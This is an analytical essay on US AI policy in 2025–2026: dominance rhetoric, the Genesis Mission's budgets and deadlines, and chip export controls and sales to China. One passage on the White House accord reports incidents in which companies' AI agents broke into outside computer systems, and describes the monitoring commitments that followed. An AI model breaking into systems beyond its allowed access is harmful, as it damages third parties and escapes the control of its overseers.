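In most of the plan, dominance means something like a very large market share. To get that, a country has to sell its systems widely, keep prices tolerable and accept that foreigners will study what they buy. A country that wants to be the only one with a capability has to do more or less the opposite, because any customer might leak it. Market share is also a matter of degree, so a country with 70% of the world's AI business dominates it even if a rival with most of the rest has models that are just as good. If China reached the same capability a year after the United States, American companies would lose some sales, but most of the plan would still make sense.

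Even in the commercial sense, dominance can hold rivals back. AI companies pay for their next models partly with revenue from the current ones, so taking a rival's customers also takes away some of its means of catching up. Dependence on foreign technology can still do harm when the technology is American. The White House warned in the plan that rivals could make America's allies dependent on them, but the remedy it offered, American technology, would leave those allies dependent on the United States instead.

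Readers of the plan have tended to focus on what concerned their own work. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025), a summary for the national security site Lawfare, described the aim as "American global AI supremacy in the race with China". *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, from the law firm McDermott, described a set of nonbinding goals whose main message to AI developers was to move quickly. Both are accurate, but someone who read only the first would be much more worried about American intentions than someone who read only the second.

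The plan's business supporters hardly mentioned supremacy in the statements that the White House collected and the American Presidency Project archived. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, called the plan "quite strong" and liked its clear mission to win the race, which for him meant removing roadblocks and helping people adopt AI. The chip designer Arm looked forward to more exports, and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, to better infrastructure and easier permits. These supporters stood to make money from the plan, and the White House would not have collected statements from its critics. Still, they have to carry out most of the plan, and they evidently read it as a plan for growth.

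### The security strategy, the Pentagon and the June order

The National Security Strategy that the White House released in December 2025 is milder than the action plan. It calls for American technology and standards to "drive the world forward" in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, which keeps the action plan's idea about standards but drops the word "unchallenged". In a passage on the balance of power, it even rejects global domination as a goal for the United States. But the same passage still promises to prevent domination by others, which a Chinese reader could take as an argument for holding China back. Elsewhere, the strategy calls for preserving the American advantage in technologies that will decide future military power, including AI.

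In the same month, Trump used the harder wording in an order against state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. The order, dated 11 December, repeated the policy of sustaining and enhancing global AI dominance. Because Trump also invokes dominance against state regulators, the word alone is poor evidence of a plan against China.

The Pentagon's version was more aggressive but narrower in scope. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, called for "military AI dominance" and an "AI-first" fighting force. He argued that moving too slowly was more dangerous than using AI systems that don't behave quite as intended. Dominance here meant defeating an enemy in battle, which every armed force wants to do. American planners were already writing about "full spectrum dominance" in 2000, when they did not expect to be the only country with aircraft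 or satellites. Hegseth also wanted the military to use the newest models within 30 days of their public release, so it would not have exclusive possession of them.

By mid-2026 the administration was more concerned with what the models themselves might do. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on innovation and security. According to the summary in the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the policy now included stronger cyber defenses and the protection of American "technological advantages from foreign adversaries", wording that implies a US lead. Trump also told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which companies disclose their models to the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the tasks resemble those in the Biden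 order that Trump had revoked on his first day back in office.

The Arms Control Association treats this as a turn towards caution, and describes the race with China as how the White House "then" saw things, in 2025. That reading is right about the handling of dangerous models, but it soon stopped matching how Trump talks about the race.

### "Whoever wins AI wins"

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. When reporters asked Trump about it the next day, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). His answer goes beyond keeping a lead, because it makes everything depend on this one contest.

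He repeated the line at the United Nations on 22 September, where he also claimed to be ahead of China "by a lot", according to Republic World's *'Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence'*. A week later, at the White House, he said the race would have one winner, one loser and no second place. ETV Bharat's *'AI కాదు- ఇకపై SI'* (2026), a report in Telugu, adds that he saw no need to work with Beijing while America was clearly ahead. La Nación's *Trump lanza su plataforma de IA* gives a less dramatic account of the same day, in which he did not want to regulate AI jointly with China because that would create more obstacles for American companies, and he wanted to keep the lead over China and everybody else.

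Trump's talk of a race without a second place was clearly harder language than the action plan's, which leaves room for a runner-up who sells fewer chips. If he meant it literally, a rival who finished a year later would lose everything, as one would expect if AGI gave its first owner decisive power. But he may equally have been speaking as he might about an election or a golf tournament. He didn't say what the loser would lose, or announce anything that would make the loss permanent. I suspect few officials in Beijing would want to rely on the looser reading, though it is probably closer to how he speaks.

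### Super intelligence as a new name for AI

Trump also announced at the United Nations that he wanted to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. On 29 September he signed Executive Order 14434, which requires agencies to use the new term and its abbreviation, SI, in official communications.

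The order gives a new name to existing technology. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* printed the full text, which defines super intelligence as whatever existing law calls artificial intelligence. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that the law covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. This definition includes programs that recommend films. The order does not use the words "dominance" or "race", and Hindustan Times attributes the new name to public relations. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community.

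The renaming could still do damage abroad. Trump's remark at the United Nations that whoever wins super intelligence wins is alarming if the term means what Hendrycks and colleagues mean by it, but fairly ordinary under the statutory definition. A translator cannot mark the difference. The order changed only the name, but it left older documents as they are, so the action plan keeps the old term. A reader who finds both terms may conclude that the goal has moved from AI to something much more powerful. The meaning could also change, because Trump gave Kratsios until 28 November to propose a legal definition that reflects the capabilities of the most advanced systems.

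### The accord and the task force

On the day of the renaming, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord followed a series of incidents in which companies' AI agents broke into outside computer systems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, and to make sure they don't hack into systems "in unintended ways". An internal team and then an outside auditor check that this monitoring works, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

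Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it has no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose who checks its work. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to make the steps law later. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks took it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

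The accord is the softest of the administration's texts on AI. Unlike the others, it addresses what American models might do by accident, and it does not concern China. The signatories wrote of a positive future for "the American people and the world". The accord also leaves ownership of the models, and decisions about who may use them, with six competing companies. A government preparing to take sole control of the technology would probably have asked for more than a board committee. On the other hand, Basu reports that Trump increasingly sees American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and Trump signed the accord on the same day that he ruled out second place. He seems to think the companies can look after safety while the race continues.

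In early October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. The military-sounding name hardened the tone. The head of the intelligence agencies would be a natural choice to run a secret program, but he would be just as natural a choice to track foreign AI projects or deal with models that break into computers. The name and the appointment are therefore not enough to show that the goal had changed. A rival would learn more from the task force's budget, its powers over the companies and its access to computing.

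### Opposition to global rules

At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. "We won't allow that to happen, frankly," he added, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). He had already rejected a "globalist scheme to control AI" at the United Nations in September, and a day later Kratsios had argued in the Security Council against new international governance structures. This time Trump was speaking in China, shortly before talks with Xi Jinping at which the two were due to discuss a channel for AI incidents.

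The longer quotation in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) is less combative than the headline phrase. Trump called the United States "the world leader in superintelligence", said the technology was bringing prosperity to people around the globe, and warned that it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. "World leader" is close to the wording of 2019. Trump directed the combative part of the speech at rules that would bind the United States.

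Refusing such rules is different from seeking a monopoly on AI. A state that wanted a monopoly might even favour them if they kept other countries from catching up. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy while it was still the only country with the bomb, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan partly because it would have let the Americans keep their weapons until the controls were working. Apart from American export controls, Trump's position leaves other countries as free as the United States to build advanced AI.

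The US rejection of international AI regulation makes it harder to reassure other countries. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, had told the same gathering a day earlier that the lack of global governance was an "enormous risk", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. International rules usually come with inspections or at least reports, which would let a rival check whether an American laboratory was close to a decisive system. Without them, a rival has to judge from speeches, budgets and export licences.

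## The Genesis Mission: what the order says, requires and has funded

The Genesis Mission is a Department of Energy program to speed up scientific research with AI. Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363. Most official talk of dominance gives outsiders little to check, but this order set a schedule, and the department has since published budgets and project lists. Rivals can therefore compare the order with what officials have built and paid for.

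### A race in the purpose clause, a research platform in the rest

In the purpose clause, Trump said America was in a "race for global technology dominance" and asked for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He didn't mention the project's secrecy or its single military product, the features that would alarm a rival most. In the same sentence, as printed in the Federal Register, he credited the project with laying the basis for the Department of Energy and its laboratories. Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, which date from the project, are now two of the department's 17 national laboratories, so the comparison partly reflects the department's own history and would have come easily to anyone drafting an order for it.

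The order's purpose clause gives reasons but assigns no duties. Those begin in section 2, and the words "race" and "dominance" do not appear from there on. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, must build and run a research system called the American Science and Security Platform. Kratsios, as the president's science adviser, leads the mission overall and brings in other agencies. Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, directs the work.

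The order doesn't create an AGI program or use the term "AGI". It also leaves out the DX rating and multiyear contracts that the commission had proposed a year earlier. The closest it comes is a hope, also in the purpose clause, for faster "AI development and utilization". Developing AI is a wider aim than using it in laboratories, but no later clause requires anyone to pursue AI development for its own sake.

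Officials kept using the harder language. In the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), Kratsios promised AI for science "at a scale no one else on the planet can match", and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, said Trump had mandated that the country be "the dominant global leader in AI". But in the same press release, the transportation secretary looked forward to a better travel experience for American families. In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, Gil complained that people reduce the mission to AI and miss that it is "AI for something".

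### How the platform works

The platform is meant to join up resources that the laboratories and their partners already have in some form.

The mission first needs usable data. Trump described the government's scientific datasets as the world's largest such collection, but a file that anyone can download is often useless for training a model because the units vary or nobody recorded which instrument took the readings. In FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, Gil said that preparing data for AI still took a huge amount of effort. Teams had prepared hundreds of datasets by then.

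The laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud services run simulations and train scientific foundation models, which learn from a broad body of data in one field and can then be used for many tasks there. Such a model might learn from protein structures or measurements of hot gas, rather than mostly from text as a chatbot does. AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision, can then use the models to choose a hypothesis, run a simulation and decide what to try next. Where the field allows it, robotic laboratories do the physical experiments and send back the results.

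One of the department's larger projects shows how the parts fit together. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company building a fusion demonstration device called SPARC, leads a team that will make a "digital twin" of it, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). A digital twin is a computer model of one particular machine that engineers keep updating with the machine's own data. SPARC will use magnets to hold a gas so hot that its atoms fuse. If the gas escapes the magnets' grip, the reaction stops and the heat can damage the walls. The operators want settings that give the most fusion without that happening, and the search for them might go like this:

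1. The researchers log in with their own institution's credentials. They pick a commercial AI model and get a key to use it, without a separate purchase.
2. They gather records from earlier fusion experiments and put them into a common format. Supercomputer simulations fill the gaps, since no one has run a machine at every setting.
3. They train a model on all this. A full simulation can take days, while the trained model gives an approximate answer in seconds.
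4. An agent uses the fast model to try many thousands of combinations of magnet current and heating. It throws out those likely to lose control of the gas and sends the best few back for full simulation.
5. The operators test the surviving settings on the real device. They compare the measurements with the prediction and use the errors to correct the twin.

In chemistry, a robot could do much of the last step overnight, but no one is likely to let an AI agent control a fusion device so soon.

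The gain comes from step 4, because researchers can make thousands of mistakes when each takes only a few seconds. But the product is knowledge about fusion machines, and the United States would be no less safe if a Chinese laboratory built an equally good twin a year later. Most of the mission's other projects are similar. The same batch of awards covers crops, geothermal reservoirs, rare earths and particle accelerators.

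Since Trump's renaming order, the Department of Energy has called this work "Super Intelligence for Science", but the projects have not changed. *The Genesis Mission Platform*, from the department, now describes the whole system as "SI-driven", though the fusion project still has "AI-enabled" in its title.

### Which deadlines the department met

Trump gave Wright six deadlines, counted in days from the signing of the order. Most are for lists, plans and reviews that stay inside the government, so outsiders can often judge whether Wright met them only from what happened afterwards.

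| Due | Task | Was it met? |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 (60 days) | Send the science adviser a list of at least 20 scientific challenges | Date unclear; applicants could seek money for work on the challenges by March |
| 22 February 2026 (90 days) | Identify computing, storage and networking resources, including those of companies | Unclear; by late February the department had named large company partners |
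| 24 March 2026 (120 days) | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more securely | Unclear; preparation of datasets was still under way in November |
| 22 July 2026 (240 days) | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities | Unclear; autonomous laboratories became one of the national challenges that month |
| 21 August 2026 (270 days) | Seek to demonstrate an initial operating capability for at least one challenge | Partly, and early: a demonstration on 22 July |
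| 24 November 2026 (one year) | Send the president a first annual report | Unclear; the order does not require publication |

The August deadline matters most because it was the first to call for a working system. The department held its demonstration a month early, at a summit in Washington. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that after several delays the audience watched a pre-recorded video, which left some of them slightly disappointed. The video showed the single login and a "Model Access Gateway" through which researchers reach commercial models. Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge said the login had been an administrative problem as well as a technical one.

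Whether this counts as an initial operating capability depends on how strictly one reads the term. The department had real software to show, and its technical director told the audience that they now had "a platform with a capital 'P'". But the director of another national laboratory was still looking forward to using the platform "as it emerges", and the research teams chosen that day had yet to gain access. A strict reader would want to see a team use the platform on one of the challenges. The order only required Wright to "seek to" demonstrate the capability, and only if he had the money, so he probably complied, though the platform was at an early stage.

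The annual report should be more informative, because it has to cover the state of the platform, the research results and any new legal powers the department thinks it needs. A request for powers over private AI laboratories would be important evidence about the mission's direction. But a rival may never see the report, because it goes to the president through Kratsios and the budget office.

After a year, the mission had produced more organisation than science. FedScoop's account of the anniversary mentions the platform, the research teams and the prepared datasets. Most teams had only been chosen in July, so they had little time to make discoveries by November. Gil calls the mission "a decade-long endeavor", and *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that its goal has grown to doubling the productivity of American research within ten years. The Manhattan Project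 took three years to produce a bomb, a result that was easier to measure than research productivity.

### Money requested, voted and awarded

The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the 2027 budget year to set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would run the mission. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists no money for that office in 2026. Most of the new money was for supercomputers at two national laboratories, Argonne and Oak Ridge, including the cost of running them.

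The mission did have other money in 2026. The Department of Energy's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification* shows that Congress approved about $889 million for AI across the department that year, up from $769 million in 2025. The total includes ordinary commercial AI tools for office work. Much of the research predates the order, and the department now coordinates it under the Genesis name. For 2027 the department requested $1.97 billion. Excluding the new office, the request was $769 million, the same as in 2025, so the White House was seeking a big increase for that office and modest cuts elsewhere.

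The cuts outside AI were larger. In April Zhang (2026) reported that the same budget would cut the department's Office of Science by $1.1 billion, or 13%, with especially deep cuts to Earth and environmental research. According to a House Science Committee briefing paper, the request for everything under Gil was $8.38 billion, only $116 million more than in 2026. So the White House proposed to pay for nearly all of the new office by shrinking other research. Gil disputes reports that he has been diverting research funds to Genesis. The budget request doesn't settle that dispute, which is about money he already controls.

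Both chambers of Congress turned down the $1.2 billion, FedScoop reports. In November, the Senate's appropriations committee proposed a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work in three existing offices. That is less than 1% of the $54.2 billion the same draft would give the department, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*. The House committee had declared its support for the mission in June but asked for more detail on costs and infrastructure, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). Neither bill had become law by late November, and the department was running on stopgap funding at 2026 levels, which expires on 11 December.

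Gil told FedScoop that he had "no bigger priority" in his life than Congress and that funding limited what the mission could do. Congress gave the Manhattan Project nearly unlimited funding, but its current members still want itemised costs for the mission, even after seeing the demos.

In March the department offered $293 million for research on the challenges and received thousands of applications. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) names 278 winners, most of them small teams at an early stage. The largest project is a three-year, $60 million effort to build nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply. In October the department added twelve larger awards worth $159 million and six small ones, bringing its count for the first year to 297 projects. FedScoop counted $250 million as allocated in July,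 so the two rounds together exceed the original $293 million. The department may have found more money, or the figures may cover different years. The July selections were not final, because the department can withdraw one while negotiating its terms.

In July the White House announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies, made up of research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and access to facilities. Some of this is probably money the agencies would have spent on similar research anyway. The announcement doesn't separate that money from new spending or give the period the commitments cover.

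FedScoop reports that companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and "tokens", the units in which AI companies charge for use of their models. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) names Microsoft, Google, AMD, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia as partners, and a wider consortium had grown to about 70 members by November. Donated tokens are hard to value because they cost the company less than their list price, and researchers who get used to its model may later pay for it.

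### A hundredth of the Manhattan Project

The table sets the Genesis figures beside the Manhattan Project's peak-year share of output, as if each sum were for a single year.

| Sum | Amount | Share of a $30 trillion economy |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak-year share applied to today | $120 billion | 0.4% |
| Agencies' commitments to Genesis, period not given | over $5 billion | 0.017% |
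| Companies' commitments, period not given | $2.5 billion | 0.008% |
| Request for the new office, 2027 | $1.2 billion | 0.004% |
| Senate committee's ceiling, 2027 | $0.47 billion | 0.0016% |

As a share of national output, the office that Congress refused to fund would have cost a hundredth of what the Manhattan Project did. The agencies' and companies' commitments together would come to about a sixteenth if they were all spent within a year, which is implausible. Share of output is the right measure of how much of its wealth a country is prepared to commit. It is less useful for judging what the money buys, because the government in 1943 had to build its own industry from nothing, while today's can rent computing from companies that already have it.

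The companies spend far more. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported capital spending of about $91 billion for 2025, a rate at which it spends $1.2 billion in under five days. The two figures cover different things. Alphabet's includes buildings and equipment of every kind, not only for AI, while the $1.2 billion is one year's request for one government office and includes running costs. The department's entire AI request for 2027 would equal about eight days of Alphabet's capital spending. Most of the national effort in AI is taking place in companies that would be spending this money without Trump's call for a historic national effort.

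ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, writes that the mission draws on about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff at the department. The Manhattan Project employed three times as many at its peak and had recruited them for that one purpose. The Genesis Mission's staff already worked at the department, and most still do the same jobs.

### Who can use it and who is kept out

Access to parts of the platform will be restricted because it runs partly at nuclear weapons laboratories. The department makes and maintains the country's nuclear warheads through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), and Trump included "production plants, and national security sites" among the resources the mission would bring together. Wright must follow rules on classified information and supplier security. Outside partners must comply with export controls, and anyone who wants access must pass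 the "highest standards of vetting". Gil told FedScoop that his teams were also thinking about counterintelligence and used AI to attack their own systems to find weaknesses.

Some of the work is plainly military. Under one of the challenges announced in July, the NNSA and the Pentagon will use AI agents to shorten the design, testing and certification of conventional and nuclear weapon components. Another is about new materials for the nuclear arsenal, and a third is about tracing the debris of a nuclear explosion to its source. The NNSA received about $283 million in 2026, nearly a third of the department's AI money. The White House asked for less for 2027, $225 million, which is some evidence that the science projects are not a cover for a weapons program.

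China has reason to watch this work, because faster production of warhead parts would matter to it even if no one ever built AGI. But the United States has kept its warhead designs secret since the 1940s, and that secrecy isn't evidence of whether it wants sole possession of advanced AI. The vetting rules aren't much better evidence, since a government that only wanted a lead would also try to stop spies from copying its data.

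University access is stronger evidence, because a program that aimed at sole possession would have to prevent it. Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects chosen in July, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four. Including partners, 342 institutions take part, among them 142 universities and 157 companies. The order also provides for student fellowships and for rules on who may own and sell the results of the research. Graduate students may well get access and publish papers, which the Manhattan Project would not have allowed.

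The openness has limits. A team studying proteins doesn't get access to warhead data, and a Chinese university would presumably fail the vetting. Keeping a rival's scientists off an American platform is a mild form of denial, because they lose one tool and can build their own. Nothing in the order restricts the chips or knowledge they would need.

The order's only provision for other countries is a short clause that directs Kratsios to identify opportunities for international scientific collaboration "to the extent appropriate", which commits him to very little. In July the White House was still promising later announcements on international engagement. Gil has discussed work with allies, according to the description of *Can AI Accelerate Scientific Discovery?*, a podcast from CSIS, a Washington research institute. A clause this weak does little to reassure rivals, and allies might reasonably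 ask what they are being invited to join.

### Could the platform support frontier AI?

The order creates no AGI program, but it could still produce the means for one. The platform must be able to support "large-scale model training". Argonne and Nvidia announced in October 2025 that Solstice, the largest machine planned for it, would have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Each chip does roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second when training a model. If one team had the whole machine for 90 days and used 40% of its capacity, it would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, which is in the range of outside estimates for the largest training runs of 2025. So the department may soon own enough computing to train a model close to the 2025 frontier.

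To train a general-purpose model itself, the department would have to stop everyone else from using the machine, including the researchers Congress is being asked to fund. It would also need people who know how to train such models, and most of them work for the companies. At present the department gets its best models from those companies through the gateway, so it has no frontier model of its own to keep from rivals.

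More worrying, the budget papers show that in 2026 the department received money from the Working Families Tax Cut Act to begin investing in cloud computing and to develop "state-of-the-art self-improving AI models" with private companies. The argument for a permanent lead depends on self-improvement, so a Chinese analyst who found that phrase next to a comparison with the Manhattan Project would have good reason to flag it.

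The phrase probably has a more modest meaning here. The department describes the purpose as AI-driven scientific research, and a model of a chemical process that improves with each experiment is self-improving in an ordinary sense, as the fusion twin would be. But an agent that can plan and run experiments on materials could also run experiments on other AI models, and one of the July challenges is to design better microelectronics for AI computing and national security. Useful results there would speed up AI development in general, and the companies would benefit first.

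The order would also let Wright add AI research itself to the list of challenges without a new order from Trump, since he has to revise the list every year in light of "emerging national needs". He would still need appropriations. A program big enough to compete with the companies would be too large to hide in a budget of this size, but the department could hide a smaller classified one, since the NNSA already has secure computers and staff with clearances.

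The Pentagon's budget deserves more attention than the Genesis Mission's for computing that the government would own. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports a request for $46 billion of "government-owned artificial intelligence (AI) infrastructure", which is 38 times what the White House wanted for the Genesis office and more than a third of today's equivalent of the Manhattan Project's peak-year spending. The administration hoped to get the money through a special budget bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Defense Daily reports that by November the leading Democrat on the Senate's defense spending panel thought Congress had run out of time for such a bill. If a later Congress approves the money, a rival will want to know whether the Pentagon uses the machines to run models that companies have already released or to train its own.

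## Chip controls and chip sales to China

A country can lead in AI without hindering its rivals, but it can keep a decisive system to itself only if they fail to build their own. The practical way to stop them is to limit their supply of chips. Training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of specialised processors. American companies design the best ones, and nobody makes them without some American technology. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022, but since December 2025 it has also approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of them to Chinese companies.

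### What needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, ranks AI chips mainly by "total processing performance" (TPP). This is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200 scores about 16,000 and its newer Blackwell chips about 36,000. Both are far above the level at which an exporter needs a licence for China.

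The exporter applies to BIS, which consults other departments, and the outcome depends heavily on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse an application unless they see an unusually good reason to approve it, so many companies don't bother to apply. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh each application separately and can attach conditions.

The 2022 rules restricted advanced chipmaking machines as well as finished chips, because China could otherwise make its own. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) concluded that BIS seemed determined to keep China from moving decisively into leading-edge manufacturing. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to the fast memory that feeds data to AI processors. It also added 140 companies and other organisations to its trade blacklist, the Entity List,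 according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024).

Unlike a DX rating, American export controls can bind a factory in Taiwan. The "foreign direct product rule" extends them to certain goods made abroad with American technology, so a Taiwanese factory may need an American licence to make an advanced chip for a Chinese designer.

### Military harm and a general lead

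In its announcement of the first controls, quoted by Mondaq, BIS said it wanted to restrict China's ability to "produce advanced military systems including weapons of mass destruction", speed up military planning and commit human rights abuses. A government with only these concerns might not object to a Chinese hospital having the best chips in the world.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason in a speech three weeks earlier, in September 2022. He said that the United States used to aim to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but that this was no longer enough, and that in advanced chips it had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". That goal sets no upper limit on the lead, which would be largest if the rival had nothing. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, one aim of the controls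 is to "choke off" China's access to the future of AI.

The two purposes are hard to separate in practice. A chip that trains a shopping assistant can also train a targeting system, and its owner can rent it to the military without moving it. A government that wants to deny chips to the Chinese military may therefore end up denying them to most of the country.

Under Trump, BIS has been more explicit about how far ahead the country should be. Its January 2026 rule on the H200 cited the need to maintain American "technological superiority" (Federal Register, 2026). It set conditions on sales meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". China could have 90% of America's computing power and still meet that standard, so the standard protects a lead.

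### Reversals since 2025

| Date | Decision | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Biden's AI Diffusion Rule extends licensing to the whole world | Tighter, on paper |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell China the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July–August 2025 | Officials agree to license the H20 after all | Looser |
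| December 2025 | Trump says he will allow sales of the H200 | Looser |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review | Looser |
| 19 November 2026 | A rule on remote access takes effect | Tighter |

Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened chip, for China to stay within the earlier export limits. The licence requirement of April 2025 stopped its sale, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for stock and orders it couldn't use. In July the company said officials had promised it licences. The next month Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips in China, an arrangement that is easier to explain by money and trade bargaining than by military risk.

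The H200 has more than six times the processing performance of the H20. Trump allowed sales of it to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% fee, but not sales of Blackwell chips. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the terms into a rule for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 that were already on sale in the United States. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay chip deliveries to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples of each shipment, and the buyer must check who uses the chips remotely.

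BIS also capped total shipments of a chip to China at half the number shipped for use in the United States. Americans can also buy newer chips, so their overall advantage would be greater than two to one. Still, a government that wanted to exclude China from advanced AI would not allow this many sales.

### Approved, shipped, stopped

For months the permission produced almost no deliveries. By May 2026 about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy the H200, but none had received any, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at Commerce, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. He described the exports as "trivial", according to the headline of Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. The word "minimal"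 comes from the headline of Li (2026), *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*.

On 19 November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing data for chip sales to China. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports that officials approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips in the six months to May, out of 3.4 million that companies had applied to sell. If all the approved chips were H200s, they would have the raw processing power of nearly 390,000 Blackwell chips, or almost four times that of Solstice, the largest machine planned for the Genesis Mission.

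About 31% of the approved chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon lists as backed by the Chinese military. These approvals are hard to reconcile with the original purpose of the controls. BIS may have judged that its conditions would keep the chips in civilian use, but Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) cites a Reuters report that a blacklisted Chinese university with close ties to the army bought H200s in October. Commerce maintains that its licence conditions were robust and protected national security.

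The same article describes how officials settled those conditions. According to a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, Commerce sent its draft to Nvidia, which asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others for comments, and the lawyer passed these on in a call with government agencies. It isn't clear whether the officials changed anything. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, which relies on three unnamed people, adds that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Officials determined to keep China from advanced AI would presumably not have hurried to approve sales, or let China's largest technology companies comment on the terms.

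Deliveries picked up in the summer, but now Beijing was holding them back. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing let in the first chips for ByteDance and Tencent case by case, and most of each company's American-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the family that includes the H200 in the quarter to 25 October, according to *Nvidia повністю перекриває експорт потужних процесорів штучного інтелекту до Китаю*, izvestia.kiev.ua's Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. At a guessed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips, around a tenth of the number approved.

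Nvidia then stopped the sales. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) dates the news to 18 November. Nvidia's interim chief executive gave no reason and didn't say whether the decision was final. With sales halted despite US approval, an observer who looked only at American licences would have thought China was much better supplied with chips than it was.

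### Third countries and the November rule

Chinese companies can also get American computing power through other countries, by smuggling servers or renting time on them. A smuggled server goes to Malaysia or Singapore with papers that name a local user, and an intermediary sends it on to China. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including its co-founder, over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology, according to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. When a Chinese company rents, the server stays abroad, and the company trains its model over the internet and downloads the result.

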